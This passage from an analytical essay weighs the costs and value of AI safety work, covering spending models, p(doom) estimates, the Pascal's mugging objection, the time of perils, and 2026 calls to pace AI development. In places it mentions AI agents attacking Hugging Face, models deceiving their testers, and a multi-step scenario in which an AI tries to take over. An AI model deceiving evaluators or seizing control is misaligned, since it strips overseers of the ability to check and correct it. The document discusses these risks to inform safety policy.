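In his model, people give up some consumption for ten years to reduce a one-time risk of extinction at the end. Without spending, the risk is 1%. Unlimited spending could remove half of it, and each year's worth of GDP removes half of whatever removable risk is left. If total spending is *g* years of GDP, the remaining risk is

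0.5% + 0.5% × 2<sup>−*g*</sup>

The remaining life of an average American is worth $10 million, or about 180 times a person's yearly consumption. Future generations count for nothing.

With these figures, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if modest weight is given to one future generation. In ten million simulations with varied inputs, the best share averages 8.1%. About two-thirds of the runs justify spending at least 1%, and a third justify spending nothing, because in those runs the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

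The baseline result looks too high on Jones's own numbers. Spending 15.8% for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point. After those ten years, the average person has thirty years left instead of forty. Jones values thirty years at $7.5 million, so the reduction in risk is worth about $25,000. The model appears to subtract only one year of this spending from people's consumption instead of ten.

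Counting the cost of all ten years of spending has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Spending then becomes worthwhile only when the risk reaches about 2.4%, so it isn't worthwhile at 1%. The best share of GDP to spend is 8.3% at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those answers would still arrive at large figures like his, but someone who thinks the risk is 1% would not.

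But Jones is also very pessimistic about what money can do. American GDP is about $29 trillion a year, and in his model spending the first year's worth removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, or about $12 billion per microdoom. On the logarithmic curve above, a $5 million career averts 16 microdooms, at about $300,000 each. For the United States alone, one microdoom means about 340 expected deaths, worth $3.4 billion at $10 million a life. That is well below the cost of averting a microdoom in Jones's model, but far above the cost on the logarithmic curve. The first few billion dollars could be an excellent investment even if spending several percent of GDP would be a waste. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

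### Whether the effect is too small to take seriously

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger can keep raising the reward until, even multiplied by the tiny probability that he will deliver it, it exceeds the value of the wallet. Most people conclude that this reasoning is flawed, and some suspect that the case for AI safety relies on it too.

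The case for working on AI safety depends on the probability that a person's own action makes the difference. A substantial probability of doom, which defenders of the work often cite, isn't enough. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but nobody should hand over the wallet, because the chance that the stranger can influence the coin is negligible.

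Thornley thinks this probability is high enough in the case of AI because almost everyone is within about four degrees of separation of presidents and the heads of AI companies. That shows a message could reach them, but not that it would change what they do.

Ordinary safety work is a better comparison. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that the chance of an engine failure causing a fatal crash is below one in a million per flight. Pilots still train for emergencies they will probably never face, and people admire them for it. On the logarithmic curve, one more career has about a one in 60,000 chance of averting doom at the 2025 headcount, and the typical researcher's 1.7 microdooms are equivalent to a chance of about one in 600,000. The graduate in the sceptical calculation has a chance of about one in 14 million if the risk is 3%, which is small but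 still far larger than the chance that the stranger's promise in Pascal's mugging is true.

Records of past accidents support aviation's figures, but the microdoom models rest only on guesses. In 2011 Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should adjust such estimates towards a sceptical starting point. GiveWell had found that the more closely it examined a charity's figures, the more unwarranted optimism it uncovered. For example, someone might expect a career to avert 0.01 microdooms, then use the model and calculate 16. If she trusts both figures equally on a logarithmic scale, her best guess is 0.4, which is a fortieth of the model's answer but more than the eighth of a microdoom that the donor needed.

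A different reply, from a reader of Thornley's post, is that if many small actions add up to a large change, it would be absurd for everyone to refuse to act because each contribution is small. Suppose 10,000 people could together cut the probability of doom by ten percentage points. Each would avert only 10 microdooms on average, but as a group they face an ordinary decision about a large benefit at a moderate cost. In any large project that either succeeds or fails, the average participant changes the chance of success only slightly. The reply works well for governments and funders, who decide for the whole group, but it is weaker for the ten-thousandth person, whose contribution may be far below average.

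Another commenter observed that people who cite a high p(doom) are often arguing about what society should do. The reply is reasonable there, because few people doubt the American government could change the outcome if it tried. An individual considering a career needs the extra step Thornley asks for.

### When safety work does harm

All these estimates assume the work helps. It could instead raise the probability of doom, most obviously by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Public warnings can speed it up too. The science writer Michael Nielsen thinks one of the biggest effects of early concern about existential risk from AI was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI.

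Bringing the critical try forward by a few days can cancel a great deal of safety research. With 1,100 people, the field does 1,100 person-days of safety work each working day before the critical try. A researcher who works 220 days a year for thirty years contributes 6,600. If her results bring the critical try forward by six working days, they remove as much work as she did in her whole career. Someone who can delay the critical try by a few weeks may therefore achieve more that way than by doing research. This calculation treats every person-day as equally useful, which is surely wrong, but the effect on timing would still be important even after a large correction.

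False reassurance works differently. Suppose a company's new system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its managers are equally likely to launch it or abandon it. The total risk is 2.5%. A safety technique lowers the danger of launching to 4%, but it also makes the managers more comfortable, and the chance that they launch rises to 80%. The total risk is now 3.2%. The technique did exactly what its inventors claimed, and people are in more danger because of it. (Unlike the argument about the climber, this one doesn't need the eventual failure to be any bigger.)

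Researchers have reasons to underrate these effects. Their careers benefit when people think the field is making progress, and they get credit for publishing an impressive idea even if it also helps people build more powerful AI.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, describes the same problem in asteroid defence. Full protection would require technology that can deflect a large asteroid, but some of the people most worried about existential risk oppose developing it. Miners and armies would want to use it too, and it might be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.

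The possibility of harm reduces a project's expected benefit but doesn't necessarily make it negative. If a project would avert 16 microdooms when it helps and cause 16 when it backfires, a 30% chance of backfiring leaves an expected benefit of 6.4 microdooms. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, the project breaks even at a 25% chance of backfiring. A field full of such projects would gain more from finding out which ones are harmful than from hiring more people to carry them all out. Safety work should therefore be chosen carefully, and some projects should stop. People worried about speeding up AI still have reason to support research with no commercial use and efforts to slow AI down, so the possibility of harm isn't a general case against safety work.

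### If the danger never passes

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that a high risk of extinction can be a reason against working to reduce it, although people who expect a high risk usually take it as a reason to do that work. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because of all the people who might live in the future. If the risk is high and stays high, humanity doesn't have much of a future to protect.

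In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks alone. Humanity has to survive this century to reach any other, so every term in the sum contains one factor for this century's survival. That factor rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*. The total becomes

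*v*(1 − *r* + *fr*)/*r* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* + *fv*

The gain is *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points but protects an expected future of only about five centuries, while halving a 2% risk removes one point and protects a future ten times as long. A reduction of fixed size, such as one microdoom, is therefore worth less the higher the risk. It is worth a hundred times as much at a risk of 0.2% per century as at 20%.

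Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) has a misleading headline. In this model, optimism makes each reduction in risk more valuable but doesn't reduce the risk itself.

The model also shows why people have to say over what period a microdoom measures risk. If every future century carries a 20% risk, extinction is certain sooner or later, and work that lowers only this century's risk can only delay it. Two people who agree on how much a project lowers the risk over the next ten years can still disagree a hundredfold about how many microdooms of total risk it averts, because they differ on how long the danger will last.

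Even so, safety work can pass the ordinary test on Thorstad's assumptions. A century in which eight billion people are alive contains 800 billion years of life. At a constant risk of 20% per century, averting one microdoom this century is worth five millionths of that, or four million years. The people alive today, with forty years left each, account for only 320,000 of those years. A value of this size is a problem for those who say that reducing existential risk is vastly more important than anything else, but much less of a problem for someone comparing a safety career with a donation to a health charity. However, a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024), argues that correcting three common errors substantially lowers the value of this work, perhaps by enough to threaten the case for doing it.

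He considers several ways the value might still be astronomical. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth half a century at today's value. If every century is instead worth the same, making that cut in this and every future century is worth five-ninths of a century.

What does rescue it is a short period of danger followed by lasting safety, which Thorstad calls the time of perils. Let the high risk *r* last for *N* centuries and then fall to a much lower level. Cutting this century's risk by *f* now gives humanity a better chance of reaching the safe period, whose value is *V*<sub>safe</sub>, and the gain is

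*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> *V*<sub>safe</sub>

The first part is never more than *v*. The second shrinks quickly as *N* grows, but it can be huge because *V*<sub>safe</sub> is about *v* divided by the later risk. The table gives the value, in present centuries, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
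|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(At one point Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and his own table give 16.) He illustrates the first column with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and will probably live a long life if she survives it. She should do all she can to get through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and might do better to enjoy the time she had.

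Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds them vague about how this would happen and how much it would help. For instance, greater unity among nations might lead each to consider everyone's safety instead of only its own citizens'. A country with 5% of the world's population would then treat the risk as twenty times as important, which is far less than the argument needs. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a more detailed model, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that in the model the risk comes from consumption, when the worst dangers come from new technology, and that the model assumes societies will spend the right amount on safety, which they are not doing now.

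One reply is that people need only give some probability to a short period of danger. In the most favourable case in the table, the reduction is worth 160 centuries, against 0.1 in the least favourable. Someone who gives the first case a 1% chance and the second 99% should value the reduction at about 1.7 centuries, nearly all of it from the first case. Even a probability of one in 1,600 for the first case would roughly double the value from 0.1 centuries. Thorstad considers this reply too easy. He thinks an initially implausible claim that nobody has supported with good evidence deserves a very low probability, and small probabilities of huge payoffs are what made the mugger's offer suspicious.

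*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, answers that confidence in a short future is also hard to justify. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. It also argues that a constant risk could be lower than people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years at the first rate and 10,000 at the second, for an average of 5,500. Averaging the two risks first would give only about 1,800 years. Uncertainty about a constant risk therefore lengthens the expected future, because most of that future comes from the case where the risk is low.

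Thorstad does not assess the route to safety that matters most here, which is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other danger. He says the question is too large for his paper. Many people who give a high p(doom) have something like this in mind. They expect most of the danger to come at the first critical try, and think an aligned superintelligence could then protect humanity from whatever came next. If they are right, the period of danger could last only decades, and the large values in the table apply. If every new generation of AI is another critical try, the danger could last as long as AI keeps improving, and Thorstad's pessimistic figures are closer to the truth.

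## What to do when the odds look poor

People who accept the case for safety work can still find it hard to carry on if they think humanity will almost certainly die anyway. Yudkowsky wrote "Death with Dignity" for them. In the essay, published on 1 April 2022, he says that humanity obviously won't solve alignment or even try very hard. He considers survival unattainable, so he suggests that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

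Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, even if the chance of survival rounds to 0% both before and after. Someone near the bottom of the logistic success curve will hardly ever see her work change the probability, but she can still count the bits it adds. Yudkowsky hoped this would keep people working.

He wasn't telling anyone to accept death or stop trying, since neither would raise the log odds. But he allowed himself to slow down. He had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because the curve is steepest there.

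*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a sympathetic summary, explains why Yudkowsky changed the goal from survival to better odds of survival. People who see no action likely to save humanity often do nothing, even though some actions would help more than others. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard. They could persuade themselves that some plan will probably work, but one false belief leads to others, and then to bad decisions. Changing the goal doesn't require them to change their beliefs, and should distort their choices less.

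The date made many readers wonder whether Yudkowsky meant it. At the end of the essay, an imaginary reader asks if it is an April Fools' joke, and he answers "Why, of course!" before advising the reader to work out what is true. Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, said in a comment that only the title and this last answer were jokes, and Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed the comment. It added that the "0%" was loose language and that MIRI didn't require its staff to share the outlook. The five MIRI researchers who answered Bensinger's 2021 survey put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The essay is a sincere account of how one very pessimistic person copes. It mostly asserts that the odds are near zero, and Yudkowsky gave his reasons two months later in *AGI Ruin*.

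### Convenient assumptions and desperate acts

Yudkowsky also wanted to stop people from reasoning, "If my plan can't work, we're all dead anyway, so I may as well assume it will." He says people who do this rarely stop at one assumption, and assume away each new unpleasant fact for the same reason. After five assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a 0.03% chance of existing, usually without having kept count.

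He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out easier than expected, in a way nobody had predicted, and because people who had accepted how bad the situation looked were ready to use the opportunity. In discussions from 2021, his example of such preparation was a trustworthy team able to run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them. Such a team would be useful after many kinds of good news, unlike a plan that depends on one particular piece of it.

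The other error is to do something reckless because the situation is desperate. Yudkowsky gives the example of lying about how much hope there is to attract money and supporters. If a real opportunity then appeared, the liars would need people to believe them and act together, but people would have no reason to do so. He expects other extreme acts to fail too, and says he won't compromise his ethics for something that would fail.

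One reader objected that people should break ordinary moral rules if it would add even one in 100,000 to the chance of survival. A defender of the essay replied that most people who try to judge such small gains get them wrong, and often mistake a loss for a gain. For example, if the chance of survival is 1% and a plan to break the rules has a 1% chance of causing a scandal that halves it, the expected loss is five times the promised gain. The plan would be worthwhile only if the chance of a scandal were below 0.2%, and people rarely know that about a plan nobody has tried.

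### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked the name. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrows an image from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should look for her "outs", the cards that would still let her win if she drew them (or if her opponent didn't), and play so that she wins if that happens. Trying to limit her losses will usually just make her lose more slowly. If she has one draw and two of the forty cards left in her deck would save her, her chance is only 5%, but she has no chance if she doesn't prepare for those two cards.

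Ladish points out that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, so the phrase suggests accepting death. He finds hope motivating and thinks a good player can stay hopeful without deceiving herself about the odds.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay put the complaint more strongly, saying that emotionally the new goal amounted to giving up. He also didn't want to survive and then look back on having aimed for dignity. This misdescribes what Yudkowsky recommends, since dignity rises only if survival becomes more likely, but it may well be how some people react to the phrase. Ladish had recently spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan will fail. Other readers found the essay steadying. Bensinger suggested that people try both attitudes and keep whichever works for them,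 which is sensible when the only evidence is anecdotes.

Ladish's analogy also has a weakness, because a Magic player knows what is in her deck, while nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive. Suppose an activist knows of one out with a 1% chance, and others she hasn't thought of have a combined chance of 3%. If a drastic plan doubles the first chance and halves the second, the total falls from 4% to 3.5%, but she will think it has doubled. Another reader imagined a hundred people each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way.

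Ladish answers that people with no outs should start by looking for some, though he admits he doesn't know of any. He also distinguishes convenient assumptions from conditions that any success would require. For example, survival might require a way to detect deception in an AI, a way to remove it, and governments that make companies use both. A researcher can work on detection without believing that the other two will arrive in time. Ladish worries more about people failing to look for good plans than about people carrying out dangerous ones. A commenter replies that it is much easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people who draw the wrong lesson could do more harm than many who draw the right one do good.

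### When log odds and probability disagree

Relying on average log odds can lead someone to rank two plans wrongly, and also to put effort in the wrong place. A funder might think two theories of alignment are equally likely. Under the first, alignment is very hard and humanity has a 1% chance of survival, while under the second the chance is 50%. She can pay for a project that doubles the odds of survival if the first theory is true, or one that multiplies them by 1.5 if the second is true. Each project achieves nothing if the other theory is true.

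| | Project for the hard case | Project for the easier case |
|---|---|---|
| Change if its theory is true | 1% to 2% | 50% to 60% |
| Average gain in log odds | 0.5 bits | 0.3 bits |
| Average gain in chance of survival | 0.5 points | 5 points |

The first project scores higher in bits, but the second adds ten times as much to humanity's chance of survival. The two measures rank the projects differently whenever the funder gives the easier theory a probability between about 9% and 63%.

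The conflict comes from calculating the log odds under each theory and then averaging them. The funder could instead start by working out her overall chance of survival, which is 25.5%. The first project raises it to 26.0%, a gain of 0.04 bits, and the second raises it to 30.5%, a gain of 0.36 bits. Higher odds always mean a higher probability, so maximising the log odds of her *overall* estimate always leads to the same choice as maximising the probability.

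This doesn't repeat the mistake of planning for convenient worlds, because the funder gives the easier theory only the weight she thinks it deserves. If she later learns that its probability is only 5%, she should switch to the other project. Yudkowsky warns against acting as if the probability were 100%.

The discussion under his essay includes a better defence of log odds, as a short-term goal. A gambler with a 51% chance of doubling her money and a 49% chance of losing everything gains on average by accepting the bet. But if she accepts ten such bets in a row, she has only about a 0.1% chance of having any money left. When more bets are coming, she should protect what she has and try to multiply it. Similarly, people who expect more chances to improve the odds of survival shouldn't stake everything on one long shot. If the chance of survival is 0.1% and the odds will double ten more times,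 humanity will end up with a 51% chance, so giving up those doublings for a desperate scheme with a 1% chance of success would make survival far less likely.

Another participant objected that anyone who expects ten more doublings should already put the chance of survival near 51%. The 0.1% figure leaves out future work. Once the funder includes that work, she can compare 51% with 1% and reject the scheme without using log odds. Probability is therefore the right measure for choosing between plans. Log odds are useful for judging a piece of research when people disagree about how likely survival is, and for noticing progress that is too small to show up as a percentage.

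### Scales of difficulty

In the funder's case, everything depended on how hard she thought alignment was. Chris Olah of Anthropic has drawn a scale of possible difficulty with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Anthropic uses a coarser division in *Core views on AI safety* (2023):

- In *optimistic* scenarios, existing techniques such as human and AI feedback are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
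- In *intermediate* scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In *pessimistic* scenarios, nobody can control an AI much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

The next table matches the two scales roughly and shows what more research and more time would achieve at each level.

| Olah's scale | Anthropic's scenario | More research | More time |
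|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Optimistic | Adds little, since companies will succeed anyway | Mostly delays the benefits of AI |
| Steam engine | Intermediate | Finds and fixes faults one by one | Months or a few years may be enough |
| Apollo | Intermediate | Works if the effort is very large | Several years, even with generous funding |
| P versus NP | Near-pessimistic | Needs a new idea, which money may not buy | Perhaps decades |
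| Impossible | Pessimistic | Can only show that the problem is unsolvable | Protects people for as long as development stays halted |

The scale measures more than the amount of work. P versus NP ranks above the Apollo program, although it has taken far less effort, because nobody knows how to solve it by hiring more mathematicians.

Rough AI-generated estimates put the work on steam-engine safety from about 1700 to 1900 at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and the work on AI safety and alignment so far at 3,600 to 27,000. If alignment were as easy as steam-engine safety, the high estimate for AI safety would mean that researchers had finished or nearly finished, and very few of them think so. The low estimate would leave at least three-quarters of the work to do. Even the high estimate is less than 1% of the millions of person-years that led to Apollo. These comparisons make it hard to believe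 that alignment is trivial, but they rule out little else about its difficulty.

### Learning which problem it is

Another measure of the difficulty is the time people would take to build AGI if they waited until they were more than 95% sure it was safe, divided by the time they will take on the current path. If AGI would otherwise arrive in six years, a ratio of 1.5 means waiting three more years and a ratio of 3 means waiting twelve more. A company might manage a three-year delay with a government's help, but a twelve-year delay would need an agreement between rival countries that lasted through several changes of government.

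Some researchers conclude that finding out how hard alignment is may now be more urgent than working on solutions. Anthropic calls finding this out one of its top priorities. The hypothetical chances of survival below illustrate how valuable that knowledge could be.

| | Build carefully | Halt development |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is manageable | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment is very hard | 5% | 50% |

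If the two cases are equally likely, always building gives a 47.5% chance of survival, always halting gives 65%, and learning which case is true before choosing gives 70%. That knowledge adds 5 percentage points if governments would have halted anyway, and 22.5 if they would build unless somebody proved to them that alignment is very hard. Most of the value therefore comes from evidence strong enough to change what governments and companies do, rather than from a researcher's private conviction.

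Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios could resemble optimistic ones until somebody builds a very powerful AI. A model that passes very hard tests may be well aligned, or it may be good at deceiving its testers. Anthropic hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will eventually tell these cases apart. If governments relied on a test that wrongly showed alignment to be manageable in half the cases where it was very hard, the chance of survival in the example above would be 59%. That is better than if they always built, but worse than if they always halted without testing. Anthropic therefore says that it should act as if it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it isn't.

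Researchers may learn little about the hard problems from good behaviour in weak systems, so to measure the difficulty they have to look for the predicted failures directly, for instance by deliberately trying to produce deception in a small model.

Anthropic describes its research as a portfolio, with some work suited to each scenario for how hard alignment could be. A critic replied that these lines of work can conflict. For example, training larger models quickly does little harm if alignment is easy but is very dangerous if alignment is nearly impossible. A portfolio makes sense for safety techniques that are useless in the wrong scenario, but it can't justify an activity that could be fatal in that scenario.

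### MIRI's case for stopping

MIRI has come to treat alignment as too hard to solve in the time available. Soares reported in 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". By 2022 neither he nor Yudkowsky knew of a new direction promising enough to work on. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research.

It now bases its case for halting development on this record and on the claim that a superintelligence built by anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. If both are right, neither better safety work at a leading company nor one company's decision to stop will be enough. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky predicted that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

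MIRI therefore wants governments to stop everyone from developing superintelligence until people can build it safely. In 2025 its researchers published the full text of a draft international agreement to do this. They concede that the agreement would give up valuable uses of AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create some ways for authoritarian rule to arise, though they think the present course creates more. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

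MIRI's failure to find a solution is weaker evidence that alignment can't be solved than it may seem. A small group tried a few approaches, most of them mathematical, and other groups could succeed with different ones. But the case for a halt requires only that researchers are unlikely to finish before somebody builds a dangerous system, and that governments can enforce a halt well enough to change that. Both could be true even if alignment is possible.

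### Why research and delay need each other

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, supports slowing AI down. He argues that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it, and that in some realistic scenarios there won't be enough time unless people restrain development. He says that anyone who admits this and still opposes all restraint is planning to die in those scenarios. But he rejects the idea that safety researchers should give up technical work to campaign for a slowdown.

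A delay is also worth more when more people are doing alignment research during it. Suppose a donor has ten grants, and each can raise either the rate of research or the time available by a tenth of its present level. Spending all ten on one doubles the total research done, while spending five on each multiplies it by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Research may also provide the evidence that persuades governments to wait. The argument for funding both fails if alignment is impossible, because then the research can't succeed and only a halt protects anyone.

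A total shutdown of AI development could also stop the experiments that the delay was meant to allow, so Carlsmith thinks a good agreement would probably have to permit safety research and let development restart when it is safe. He also worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He therefore puts most emphasis on "building the brakes", which means making restraint possible in case stronger evidence shows that people need it.

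Carlsmith uses an example involving two countries to argue that rivals won't necessarily race whatever happens, as many people assume. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and if the rival does, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. Rushing is your better choice if the rival is rushing. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction in exchange for a better position if people survive. Suppose that mutual restraint leads to a world halfway in value between one you lead and one the rival leads. Holding back is then better if you think a world led by the rival is worth more than about a ninth of a world led by you. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other, so a credible promise could be enough to prevent a race, but only if both sides believe in the danger.

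### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, the head of a leading AI company called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks present models can teach researchers a great deal, and that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

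Two developments changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
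3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder wanted the time gained by pacing to go toward work such as interpretability, alignment with human values, more careful operations and longer testing. He wasn't asking companies to stop training models.

Other leaders of the industry quickly agreed. *‘We must slow the pace’*, in the Financial Express, quotes Sam Altman promising that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and Elon Musk saying that Amodei was right. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter calling for the ability to pace development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered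 the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Whether an extra year or two would be enough depends on how hard alignment is. In the earlier model, the effort required could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. If three years of work remained before the critical try, one or two more years at the same rate would raise the chance of success by about four to seven percentage points. If AI made the work ten times as fast during the extra time, the gain would be 21 to 29 points. Amodei's hope of a great reduction therefore requires either that researchers are already close to a solution or that they can trust AI to do much of the work.

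In a second essay, at the end of November, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the idea but estimated that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are median results from a very uncertain model, but even the longest delay is less than half of the year Amodei had asked for.

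Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thought people could build AI safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

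## Why researchers disagree about survival

Amodei and Lifland disagree about what the same technology will do, and so do most people who publish a probability of doom.

In September 2026, Axios listed estimates of the chance of doom from AI: 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, gave no number but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton said that all such estimates are wild guesses. Axios doesn't give a time limit for the estimates or say how much safety work they assume, so ranking them means little.

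In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites both this estimate and one by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt thinks people could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7% if they had the political will to coordinate internationally and invested heavily in safety. The two figures are almost the same, even though Dalrymple assumes no further alignment progress and Greenblatt assumes a large effort. Greenblatt calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try", so he would presumably give a higher figure if people tried less.

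In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) can't see how the probability of extinction could be below 25% on the current trajectory. He thinks humanity may still solve alignment, but only by luck unless people start taking the problem far more seriously.

Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, are much less worried. In a survey from May and June 2026, their median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.4% (Robins, 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*). Still, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the survey, says that superforecasters and experts alike see a better than even chance of AI causing a major harmful event by 2050.

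| Who | Outcome | Assumption about effort | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | Extinction | No further progress on alignment | 5–8% |
| Greenblatt | Existential catastrophe from misalignment | International coordination and heavy investment in safety | 7% |
| Dickens | Extinction | Current trajectory | At least 25% |
| 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | None specified | Median 25% |
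| Superforecasters, mid-2026 | At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | None specified | Median 2.4% |

The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so even people who attend the same meetings and read the same papers disagree enormously.

### Two ways to multiply

People often estimate the probability of doom by dividing the future into steps, assigning each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. The result depends heavily on whether the steps lead to disaster or to survival.

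Suppose disaster requires five things: people build AI far more capable than themselves, it has goals they didn't intend, their safeguards miss this, the AI tries to take over, and it succeeds. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the probability of disaster is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%.

Now suppose survival requires five things: researchers find an alignment method that works on superhuman AI, the leading company uses it, its competitors use it too, nobody removes the safeguards from a stolen copy, and the method keeps working as AI improves. If each of these also has an 80% chance, humanity has a 33% chance of survival and a 67% chance of doom. A person who hears the ten steps one at a time might find 80% reasonable for each, even though the two totals contradict each other.

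| Number of steps, each 80% likely | Doom if disaster needs every step | Doom if survival needs every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% |

Longer lists widen the gap. Splitting one step into two shouldn't change the total probability, so each half of an 80% step needs a probability of about 89%. Someone who gives each half 80% lowers the total just by describing the step in more detail.

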